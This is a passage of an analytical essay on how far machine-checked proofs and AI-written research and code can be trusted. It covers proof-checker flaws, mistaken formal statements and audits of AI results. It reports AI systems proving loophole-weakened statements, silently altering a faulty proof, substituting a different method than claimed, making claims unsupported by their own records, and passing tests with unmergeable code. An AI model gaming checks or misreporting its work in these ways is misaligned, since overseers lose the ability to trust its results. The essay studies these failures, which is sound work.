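or 1 in 400. The second kernel still helps a great deal, since the probability with only one kernel would be 1 in 20. But what multiplies here is the chance that each kernel has a flaw, and this is far larger than the chance that an ordinary mistake gets through. If the kernels' flaws are also correlated, for example because one adapted code from the other, even this figure is too low. With a correlation of 0.4, both kernels have a flaw with a probability of about 2.2%, or 1 in 46.

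These numbers are invented, and 1 in 400 is the worst case, since some pairs of flaws can't be combined in one proof. But they show how much the reliability of a checked proof depends on its producer. With a base rate of one in a thousand and an f of 1 in 400, a proof that passed both kernels would have only a 29% chance of being right. The calculation also shows why current versions matter. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the Collatz disproof, even though nobody had yet noticed the flaw in Lean's kernel.

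There are several reasons to think the Riemann proof doesn't exploit a flaw. It passed the checkers after the summer's repairs, and it passed more of them than the Collatz disproof did. An exploit would probably also have shown up when Sernau shortened the code. Gopinathan could reduce the false disproof to a few lines because a flaw that can be used to prove one false statement can be used to prove any other, so the number theory around it was unnecessary. Sernau and Claude removed more than 99% of Alpöge's code and still needed 76,000 lines, but this is only moderate evidence because they weren't looking for an exploit. Robin's inequality adds no evidence, because anyone who can prove a contradiction can also prove Robin's inequality.

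The best evidence comes from con-leche and con-ron. If every checker accepts a proof, the proof can be invalid only if the most reliable checker is wrong, even if the other checkers' errors are strongly correlated. Both of July's kernel flaws were programming mistakes, and a correct proof about a checker's code rules out such mistakes.

Even these two checkers rest on some assumptions. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logic as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency, so a proof that a checker for all of Lean's logic never accepts a contradiction has to assume something that Lean's logic can't prove. The compiler that turns the checker into a running program and the computer that runs it also have to work correctly. Con-leche is written in Lean, so Lean's kernel has probably checked the proof of its correctness, and a flaw in the kernel could in principle affect Con-leche too.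 But the people who wrote that proof would have to have triggered the flaw by accident, which is far less likely than an AI system finding it after many attempts.

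## What a machine-checked proof leaves unverified

Even if the kernel is sound, the formal statement of a machine-checked proof may not mean what the people relying on it think it means. The Riemann hypothesis already had a formal definition in Mathlib, but most formal statements get far less attention, and AI systems now write many of them. A proof about a program also assumes that the hardware and other unproved parts work. Some properties that people want from AI systems, such as harmlessness, have no accepted formal definition.

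### Statements that are easier than intended

In the 18th century Leonhard Euler conjectured that four positive fifth powers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find an exception:

27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5

Suppose someone asks an AI system for such an exception in Lean but forgets to require positive numbers. The system can answer with five zeros, and the kernel will accept the proof.

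An empty domain has a similar effect. A claim about every member of a set is true if the set is empty, because there is no member for which it could fail. This happened with a formal version of the Navier-Stokes problem in a public code repository. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether their smooth solutions always last forever or can break down. In the forum thread *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), Tomas Skrivan noticed that the formal version let the prover choose the region in which the fluid flows, including an empty one. Every equation holds in an empty region, so Mirek Olšák needed only a few lines to prove that no solution ever breaks down. The formal version also mistakenly required a real number to equal infinity, which Olšák used to prove that no smooth solution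 lasts forever. Lean accepted both proofs, although neither involves any fluid dynamics.

Lean also gives values to expressions that mathematicians leave undefined. Dividing 2 by 0 gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how this can hide an error. Suppose someone defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and observes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts a proof of the equation.

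Mistakes of this kind are more common among proved statements than among all statements, because some mistakes make a statement trivial and therefore easier to prove. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 formal statements are mistaken, with 50 of them trivial and 50 impossible to prove. An AI system that proves 20% of the 900 correct statements and all of the trivial ones produces 230 proofs. The kernel accepts all 230, but 50 of them, or 22%, are proofs of mistaken statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a real case, in which an AI system called Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. It did so by proving a formal version weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the difference until then.

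### How often formal statements are wrong

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* also audited five collections of formal problems that researchers use to test proof-writing systems. Its automatic checkers examined 13 versions of these collections, about 10,000 problems in total, and raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of the warnings, the checkers could prove that something was wrong, such as a statement that was impossible to prove or trivially true. Half of the 398 were axioms in one collection, ProverBench, and a solver could cite these axioms as proof. The checkers also found 79 statements with a concrete counterexample.

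These counts don't give an error rate, because the audit counted different versions of the same problem separately. Many of the warnings may also be harmless. For example, 1,518 of them are about divisions where the checker could not show that the divisor was nonzero.

The checkers can't detect whether a statement matches the original problem, so the audit also tried language models. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. An expert would have to read about four warnings to find each real error.

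Defects in the formal statements can make a proof-writing system look worse or better than it is. When auditors corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, one system proved 3 of them and another proved 2. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered the systems' scores.

Even careful experts make mistakes in formal statements. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand, without proofs. They reviewed every statement for missing hypotheses and wrong edge cases. They then ran three AI audits, with Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Fable 5 again.

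For 32 papers, the audits found nothing of mathematical significance. For 7, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false. One of these theorems bounds a probability by a multiple of log ℓ, but the bound fails when ℓ is 1 because log ℓ is then 0. For the other 11 papers, the audits found mistakes in the team's own formal statements.

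The experts' reviewed statements therefore had an error rate of at least 22%. The rate may be higher for harder mathematics, since the team had rated 36 of the 50 papers as the easiest kind to state. Browning and colleagues corrected the mistakes before publishing the statements, and nobody has reported another since, so the error rate in the published statements is probably much lower. By 2 October 2026, AI systems had proved 40 of the 50. The proofs show that those 40 statements are true, but some may still be too weak.

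A larger collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 statements on the same date, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections of misstatements. That is about one correction for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed several.

### Translating the statement back

One way to look for misstatements is back-translation, in which an AI system or a person puts the formal statement into ordinary language and someone compares the result with the original. A literal back-translation of the faulty fifth-power problem would ask for five natural numbers, without the word "positive". But a translator who recognises the famous problem may add the missing word without noticing. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the back-translation must also be faithful, which is the same difficulty in the other direction.

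They also prove that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument uses definitions like the one of n above, but with arbitrary polynomial equations. To know whether such an n exists, the translator would have to solve a problem that no algorithm can solve in general. This is a worst-case result and does not rule out a useful translator. Few theorems depend on such definitions, and a translator can state the existence of n as an explicit assumption, so that readers can see the question is still open.

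If the formal statement is faithful, a machine-checked proof shows that the theorem is true, but not that a written argument for it is right. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true inequality with a faulty proof and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The model corrected the fault without saying so and returned a valid proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations can break down. An estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code requires five and is therefore weaker. The researchers accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger estimate can't rely on the Lean proof for it.

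Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose a procedure that combines back-translation with other checks:

1. A person states the claims and what would count as success. Nobody may change the claims once the checks begin.
2. Several tools check each claim. The AI system writes a separate formal version for each tool, always from the original claim, so that it doesn't copy a misreading from one version to the next.
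3. The AI system translates each version back literally.
4. An audit compares the versions with the claims. It also changes one hypothesis or number at a time and repeats the check. If the check still passes without a hypothesis that should matter, the formal version didn't use it.
5. A person decides what to do about each discrepancy and each ambiguous claim.

They tried the second and third steps on two short claims. One was that the maximum of xe^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so Lean disproved that it is exactly 0.37 and proved that it rounds to 0.37. Only the person who made the claim can say which they meant.

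Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit on this example, and they acknowledge that they have not measured how often their procedure finds deviations or how much human time it takes. The same AI system writes all the formal versions and carries out the audit, so it may misread a claim the same way every time. The researchers suggest testing the procedure on claims with known verdicts, which would measure its detection rate, as the *BMJ* did for its reviewers.

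### Bugs outside the proof

For a program, the formal statement is a specification. De Moura describes how a colleague had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and prove theorems about it. The main theorem says that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. Claude chose the size limit to complete the proof, and the theorem doesn't cover larger data.

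Taken alone, this theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged when compressing and decompressing. It doesn't show that compressed files are smaller or that other programs can open them. The new program, lean-zip, also passed zlib's existing tests, but those cover only particular cases.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, which ran the attack, would not know that anyone had proved the code correct. In about 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

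The first bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. On a 64-bit computer, numbers wrap around to 0 after 2^64 − 1, so a request for 2^64 − 1 bytes reserves only 23. The program may then write far more data than fits, which an attacker can sometimes exploit. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the bug.

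The second bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, which no theorems cover. The code uses the file size recorded in the archive without checking it, so a tiny file with a recorded size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

The lack of memory errors in the verified code is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems. Lean prevents most such errors in any program, proved or not, and a fuzzer that looks for crashes can miss a wrong output.

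A study of three other verified systems provides better evidence. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
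| Specification | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Several of the 11 bugs came from false assumptions about the network. One was that each client request would arrive in one piece, and Verdi's server crashed if it received only part of one. Another was that no message would arrive twice, and in Chapar a duplicate could overwrite newer data with older data. Two of the bugs in the tools could make a verifier accept incorrect programs.

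Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs, including errors in the protocols. They found no protocol errors, which is impressive because unverified systems of this kind have many. Most of the bugs they did find were in a few hundred lines of connecting code, and the testing tools they built can detect 13 of the 16. Developers can therefore use a proof to decide where to concentrate their tests. The three systems were research prototypes, though, so the proportions may differ in commercial software.

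The same pattern appears in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves like the original. *QED at Large* (2020) reports that Csmith, which tests compilers with random programs, found 79 bugs in the GCC compiler and 202 in the LLVM compiler, but none in the verified parts of CompCert. But GCC and LLVM do much more than CompCert, so they have more room for bugs. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) found that most of CompCert's known bugs were in the unverified last stage, which expands and prints the processor's instructions. None were in the verified parts or came from a flaw in the proof checker.

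The developers of the seL4 operating system core stated that their 2009 proof assumed the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware all worked correctly. They also assumed that no device could write to memory without the core's permission. Later work removed the compiler from this list for some processors by proving that the compiled program matches the C code.

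The hardware assumption can fail too. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre attacks, in which one program infers another's secrets from how long the processor takes. A proof about C code can't rule out such attacks. De Moura gives the related example of an encryption library that can produce all the right outputs but run slightly longer for some keys, which lets an attacker learn something about the key. Someone has to specify separately that the running time must not depend on the key, and then prove it.

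### Properties that nobody can decide or define

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, limits what any checker can do. If some programs have a certain behavior and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behavior.

No algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. If one could, it could also tell whether any program that doesn't delete files will finish. We could add a final line that deletes a file, and the new program would delete one exactly when the original finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will finish.

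Rice's theorem does not rule out proving AI-written software safe. The theorem concerns a checker that has to judge every possible program. A checker that rejects every program without a valid proof will reject some safe programs, but it will accept no unsafe ones. The producer can avoid most of these rejections by writing the program and the proof together, as Claude did with lean-zip.

The main obstacle to proving properties of neural networks is the amount of computation required. A typical task is to prove that no small change to a particular image will change how a network classifies it. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. Since each unit can do either, 300 units have 2^300 combinations, too many to check one by one. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this kind of problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method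 that is fast in every case. Their tool did handle networks of 300 units that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

Newer tools rule out many combinations at once. Since 2022 the annual competition for such tools has included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, one of the largest networks on which anyone has attempted exact proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many. Proofs about the classifier also cover only small changes to particular images, so they don't show that it recognises images correctly in general.

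A faster tool would still need a property to prove, and "harmless" has no accepted formal definition. The same description of a poison may help a doctor treat a patient or a murderer choose a method. A definition of harm would have to account for who reads a text, what they already know and what they will do with it, and people disagree about which effects count as harm. "Useful" has the same problem. De Moura acknowledges that the specification of a medical device or a voting system involves values, and asks who should decide what "correct" means. Writing the specification formally makes that choice visible but doesn't settle the disagreement.

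Narrower properties are easier to state. For example, a company can require that its AI agent never send an email without a person's approval. Engineers can prove that the program controlling access to the email account enforces this rule, without having to prove anything about the neural network.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, which extends this approach to AI systems that act in the physical world. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the model, the system meets the specification or its chance of failing is below a stated limit. For a power grid, the model would cover the lines, generators and possible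 levels of demand, and the specification might say that no line ever carries more than its capacity.

Critics mainly doubt the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that a proof applies only to the model, and that nobody can model a human body or a society accurately enough for the proof to guarantee anything about the real one. The bugs Fonseca and colleagues found support this concern, because the developers of verified systems made false assumptions even about a computer network, which is far simpler than a society.

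Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to be exact, because it can allow for a range of possibilities and a monitor can switch to a simple backup system when observations fall outside that range. This is a good answer for a power grid, where problems show up quickly and engineers know how to shut equipment down safely. It is less convincing for an AI system that gives medical or political advice, because the harm may appear years later and there may be no safe state to return to.

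Another objection is that harm is hard to define. Supporters suggest starting with systems that have a limited task and a precise specification. That would leave out general-purpose assistants, which cause much of the concern, unless companies were willing to replace them with narrower systems.

The computation needed to verify large neural networks is less of a problem, because the verifier can check each plan or program the network produces instead of the network itself. Mathematicians already do this when they use a kernel to check proofs written by large language models. The proposal is most promising for software and well-understood machinery, because for most other uses the proof would depend on a world model that nobody knows how to build.

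### Cheaper proofs and the work of specifying

According to ImperialViolet (2026), proving even quite simple things by hand can take entire days, and the developers of seL4 spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the software.

AI has sharply reduced the human work of formal proof in several reported cases. According to de Moura, one mathematician with an AI agent wrote a 25,000-line formal proof of the Prime Number Theorem in three weeks. An earlier version took dozens of people more than a year. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that ten AI agents built a small programming language in a weekend and proved 52 theorems about it, while de Moura wrote none of the code. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated system that proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs with "near-zero" human labour. These are the developers'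 own accounts of successful projects, so they don't show how often such attempts fail or how much work a typical project takes.

Experts took ten months to write the 50 Annals statements, and AI systems then proved 40 of them within seven weeks of their release on a public leaderboard. The proofs took less time than the statements, whereas for seL4 proving took most of the effort. The comparison is rough, because the AI systems had an advantage in that the original papers already contained proofs, and different teams used different amounts of computing power and human help.

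Experts can therefore spend more of their time on specifications. To make that work easier, De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. A person can read the slow version, and an AI system can prove that both always give the same output. This only works if the slow version is correct. If Sumner had used the original Bun as the specification for his port, a proof would have required the port to copy Bun's off-by-one error.

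AI systems can also write the specifications, as Syme's does. The number of theorems is then little evidence of reliability, because many of them may state things that nobody needed to know. But trying to prove a specification can reveal mistakes in it or in the program. Syme's system found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. De Moura reports that researchers using another tool, Veil, found an inconsistency that two separate tools had missed in an earlier formal verification of the Rabia protocol.

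The amount of work left for experts depends on what they need to specify. Mathematicians who wanted to rely on the Riemann proof had to check a short statement and the definitions behind it, whereas a full specification of Bun would have to describe everything its users depend on.

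## The record of technical work delegated to AI

Before delegating a task to an AI system, a person would like to know how often similar tasks have succeeded. This share is the base rate b in the formula for a passed check. Calculating it requires counting both failures and successes, but companies that announce their AI systems' achievements seldom publish both counts. The record is most detailed in mathematics, where outside experts have graded several batches of attempts.

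### Google DeepMind's 700 Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős. At the end of October 2025 the list had 1,105 problems, with 685 marked as open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

In early December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on 700 problems marked as open. Feng and colleagues describe the results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). Aletheia checks its own answers and drops those it judges to be wrong. Experts then graded the rest:

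| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Candidate answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Candidates on which the experts reached a clear verdict | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct, and an answer to the question Erdős intended | 13 |

Of the 200 graded candidates, 137 had a fundamental error, so only 31.5% of those that passed the AI check were correct in any sense. Another 50 correctly answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often because the list's wording left a loophole. Experts had to read about 15 candidates for each one that answered the intended question.

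*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that five of those 13 answers seemed to be original and that the other eight problems already had solutions in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) counts only four problems as solved autonomously. Depending on the count, Aletheia found a new solution to 0.6% or 0.7% of the problems it tried.

"Open" on Bloom's list of Erdős problems means only that he doesn't know of a solution. OpenAI researchers overlooked this in October 2025, when they announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found ten published solutions that Bloom had missed. Finding published proofs is useful, and a referee may already have checked them. But proving something new is harder, and a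 record that mixes the two tasks will overstate how often the system succeeds at it.

### The First Proof trial

A fairer test fixes the list of problems in advance and keeps the answers secret. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians did this with First Proof, a set of ten lemmas from their own current research. They had proved all ten but published none of the proofs. According to Liu, about five of the solutions by an internal OpenAI model were considered correct after expert review. Aletheia produced six solutions that a majority of assessors accepted.

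eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one. Scientific American reported that experts began to question several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the organisers revealed the answers. Ten problems is also a very small sample, and five correct out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81% for the true success rate.

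Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify, an AI checker that looks for errors and then validates them, on 94 graded solutions from the first and second rounds of First Proof. Only 35 of the solutions (37%) were valid. The collection was assembled to test a checker, so 37% is not the success rate of any particular system. It suggests, however, that an unchecked AI proof of a research lemma was more likely wrong than right in the first half of 2026.

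### Results that companies announce one at a time

The best-known AI results in mathematics are single announcements with no count of attempts, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. How far to trust one depends largely on the form of the result. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude. The conjecture is roughly that a polynomial map is reversible if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Anyone with algebra software can check the counterexample by computing that determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Someone had verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day.

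In August Alpöge and two colleagues announced Hadamard matrices of twelve new sizes. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The smallest new one has 668 rows, and a computer can check it in seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. The same month Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript, again written with Claude, which claims to settle a question from 1947 about the six-dimensional sphere. There is no similarly quick way to check that result. Liu reports that someone has formalised the proof in Lean and that experts consider the construction plausible, but they were still examining it in November.

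OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 in mathematics and computer science all came with proofs in Lean, so they are probably correct. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives the cost of finding them, but Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not mention how many other problems it had tried without success. Without that number, a mathematician can't use the ten results to estimate how likely AI is to solve another problem.

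Experts told Scientific American that two of the ten results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. This makes the proofs weaker evidence of how the system would do on a problem whose main idea nobody has published yet, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations can break down in finite time. The proof came from an internal model that the company called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A large group of AI agents worked on it for about 88 hours, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. The Lean code has about 230,000 lines.

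The proof covers a fluid with an outside force acting on it. OpenAI considers the problem solved because the Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem statement allows such a force in the version that requires a proof of breakdown. The institute has said the problem is "apparently" solved and the solution still needs review, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the paper and the code but accept that the code establishes the main theorem.

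The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies it. As with the two August results, the dispute doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but if the accusation is correct, the proof is weaker evidence of the model's ability.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their own proof, written with much help from AI, for a fluid without an outside force. The proof comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean code. When Liu wrote his notes, nobody had checked it independently, and the numerical part of the argument was not public.

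### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 comes closest to a record with a denominator. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes "an initial 722" manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families. A family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Some accounts give 706 results. Alternative proofs could explain the difference, since two manuscripts that prove the same theorem contain only one result.

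International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. For most results, OpenAI followed one fixed procedure, which used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions include two of the most prominent claims: a large region in which the Riemann zeta function has no zeros, and a case of the Hodge conjecture.

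About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release had a Lean proof, according to the company's release notes, cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative put the share released without full verification at about half, which is lower than the roughly 58% without a Lean proof. OpenAI may count some results as verified without a Lean proof, or the representative may have been counting something other than main results.

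The label "formalised" also doesn't always refer to the headline claim. Among 38 prominent families that Xie examined, the label covered at least part of the main result in 19 and only a companion result in five others. He did not compile any of the code himself. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The 42% may therefore vary a good deal between fields.

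**Known errors.** A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. The company also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify what each result depends on. According to Fakti, OpenAI says it found the faults in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), however, credits outside experts with detecting the sign error.

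The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the 722. This is a minimum, because nobody has carefully checked a random sample. In the only systematic check that Liu mentions, OSVerify found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it examined, which apparently came from this release. The people who built the tool ran the test, and the eleven preprints were not a random sample, since each claimed progress on a central problem. A random sample with the same result would show, at 95% confidence, that at least 76% of the manuscripts contain such a mistake.

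The two figures also measure different things. The preprints' main conclusions still held after correction, so a reader who needs only the theorem has much less to worry about than one who wants to reuse a step of the argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

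Outside confirmations are still few. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the results as confirmed by OpenAI's new advisory group of mathematicians, but according to Mediafax, the group said that its involvement does not validate them. An earlier OpenAI result, from May, is better confirmed. It disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and nine mathematicians verified the argument and wrote an explanation. Assigning nine experts to each of the 372 families would require more than 3,300 assignments.

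The results in the release that have a Lean proof of the headline claim therefore need a separate reliability estimate from those that don't. Results with a Lean proof are very likely true as formally stated, and the remaining question is whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites an argument by Kallel and El Louadi that the statements a person has to audit are only a small fraction of such a proof. For the other results, the best available guide is the record of earlier AI proofs, such as First Proof. That record may be too pessimistic, because the model is newer and OpenAI chose what to publish. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

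The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026) warns that AI can produce "plausible but unreliable (or even incorrect) arguments" that are hard to tell from correct proofs. The warning extends to formal proofs, because translating between ordinary and formal mathematics is difficult. The declaration also objects to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts before other mathematicians can evaluate them. It grew out of a conference of about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists and others, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

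### AI systems that run research projects

Whether empirical research is good enough is partly a matter of judgement, whereas a mathematical proof has a definite standard. The natural graders are therefore people who have already worked on the same question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) used questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all of the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

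Both projects were rejected, but a sample of two shows at 95% confidence only that at least 22% of such projects would fail. The original authors may also have been strict with work that took a different approach from their own. Still, the study separates whether the code ran from whether the research was acceptable. The agents wrote and ran all the code successfully, so a record of completed projects would have counted both as successes, even though the original authors would not accept the research.

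Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, looked at a narrower question, which is whether an AI system's claims match its own sources, code and experiments. They audited four systems that carry out research projects, including their own, called Xcientist. Each system had worked on memory for AI agents, traffic forecasting and a type of neural network for physics problems. For every claim, the audit asked up to three questions:

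- Do the cited sources contain the evidence that the claim attributes to them?
- Is the method described in the claim the one that actually ran?
- Do the experiments support the conclusion?

An early version of Xcientist's forecasting project shows how a claim can fail the second question. The plan was to add a correction to an existing model, Graph WaveNet. The system replaced the model instead, so the score did not measure the effect of the planned correction. Later versions restored the original model.

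The auditors could often not tell whether a claim was right, because the records were missing. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on the 198 records they had been unable to verify. Combining the counts from both rounds gives:

| System | Records | Unverifiable at first | Mismatches after both rounds | Still unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | 111 | 50% | 8% | 8% |
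| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 59% | 14% | 8% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 42% | 19% | 6% |
| Xcientist | 362 | 7% | 1% | 1% |

In the first round, the auditors confirmed mismatches in only 4% of the three rival systems' records. After the wider search, the figure was 14%, so treating the unverifiable claims as correct would have understated the error rate by a factor of more than three. Treating them all as wrong would have been a larger mistake, because about two thirds of the 198 claims turned out to have support.

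People then reviewed 20 selected records and kept 14 of the automatic labels. All six changes favoured the AI systems. The reviewers found more records that supported five claims the automatic audit had labelled unverifiable, and one mismatch came from misreading the scope of a claim. The 20 were not a random sample, and the reviewers could use evidence that the automatic audit didn't have, so the 70% agreement rate doesn't measure the audit's accuracy. But the mismatch rates in the table could well be somewhat too high.

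Xcientist's lead needs similar caution. Its developers ran the audit, and they had built Xcientist to keep exactly the records the audit looks for. The systems also made different claims, and cautious claims are easier to support. Above all, the audit counts a claim as supported if it matches its evidence, even if that evidence is wrong.

### Software that passes its tests

Software has by far the largest volume of delegated work. He et al. (July 2026) studied 802 developers and found that their output rose to 2.09 times its baseline. The share of changes that teams accepted into the program (merged) stayed flat, as did the share they later undid (reverted).

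A flat revert rate looks reassuring, but with twice the output it still means twice as many reverted changes. The rate also depends on much more than quality. Roughly,

revert rate = share of changes that are faulty × share of faults people notice × share of those they fix by undoing the change

A team that spends the same total time on review as before has a little less than half as long for each change. If the share of faulty changes doubled and reviewers, with twice as much to read, noticed half the proportion of faults they did before, the revert rate would stay the same.

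The last factor matters too, because developers usually repair a large change by adding another one. Sumner's team fixed all 19 known regressions in the Bun port and kept the port, so a count of reverts would show no problem with it. Such a count also misses unexploited security holes and working code that is hard to maintain. It is a good way to detect changes that break something visibly and soon, so the study gives some evidence that AI assistance has not caused a surge in obvious breakage, but very little evidence about slower kinds of damage.

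A more direct method is to ask a program's maintainers whether they would accept a change. In August 2025 METR published a small study in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks. METR staff read the passing solutions and found none ready to merge. Typical problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code quality. METR estimated that fixing them would take 20 to 30 minutes per solution.

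METR followed this in March 2026 with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and it counts a solution as correct if it passes hidden tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without relying on the test results. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

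Maintainers are strict and not always consistent. When shown some of the original human solutions, which the projects had merged, they would have accepted only 68%. METR adjusted its estimate for this, and about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests still fell short. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments. Newer systems may do better, but a team that merges whatever passes its tests shouldn't assume so without its own review.

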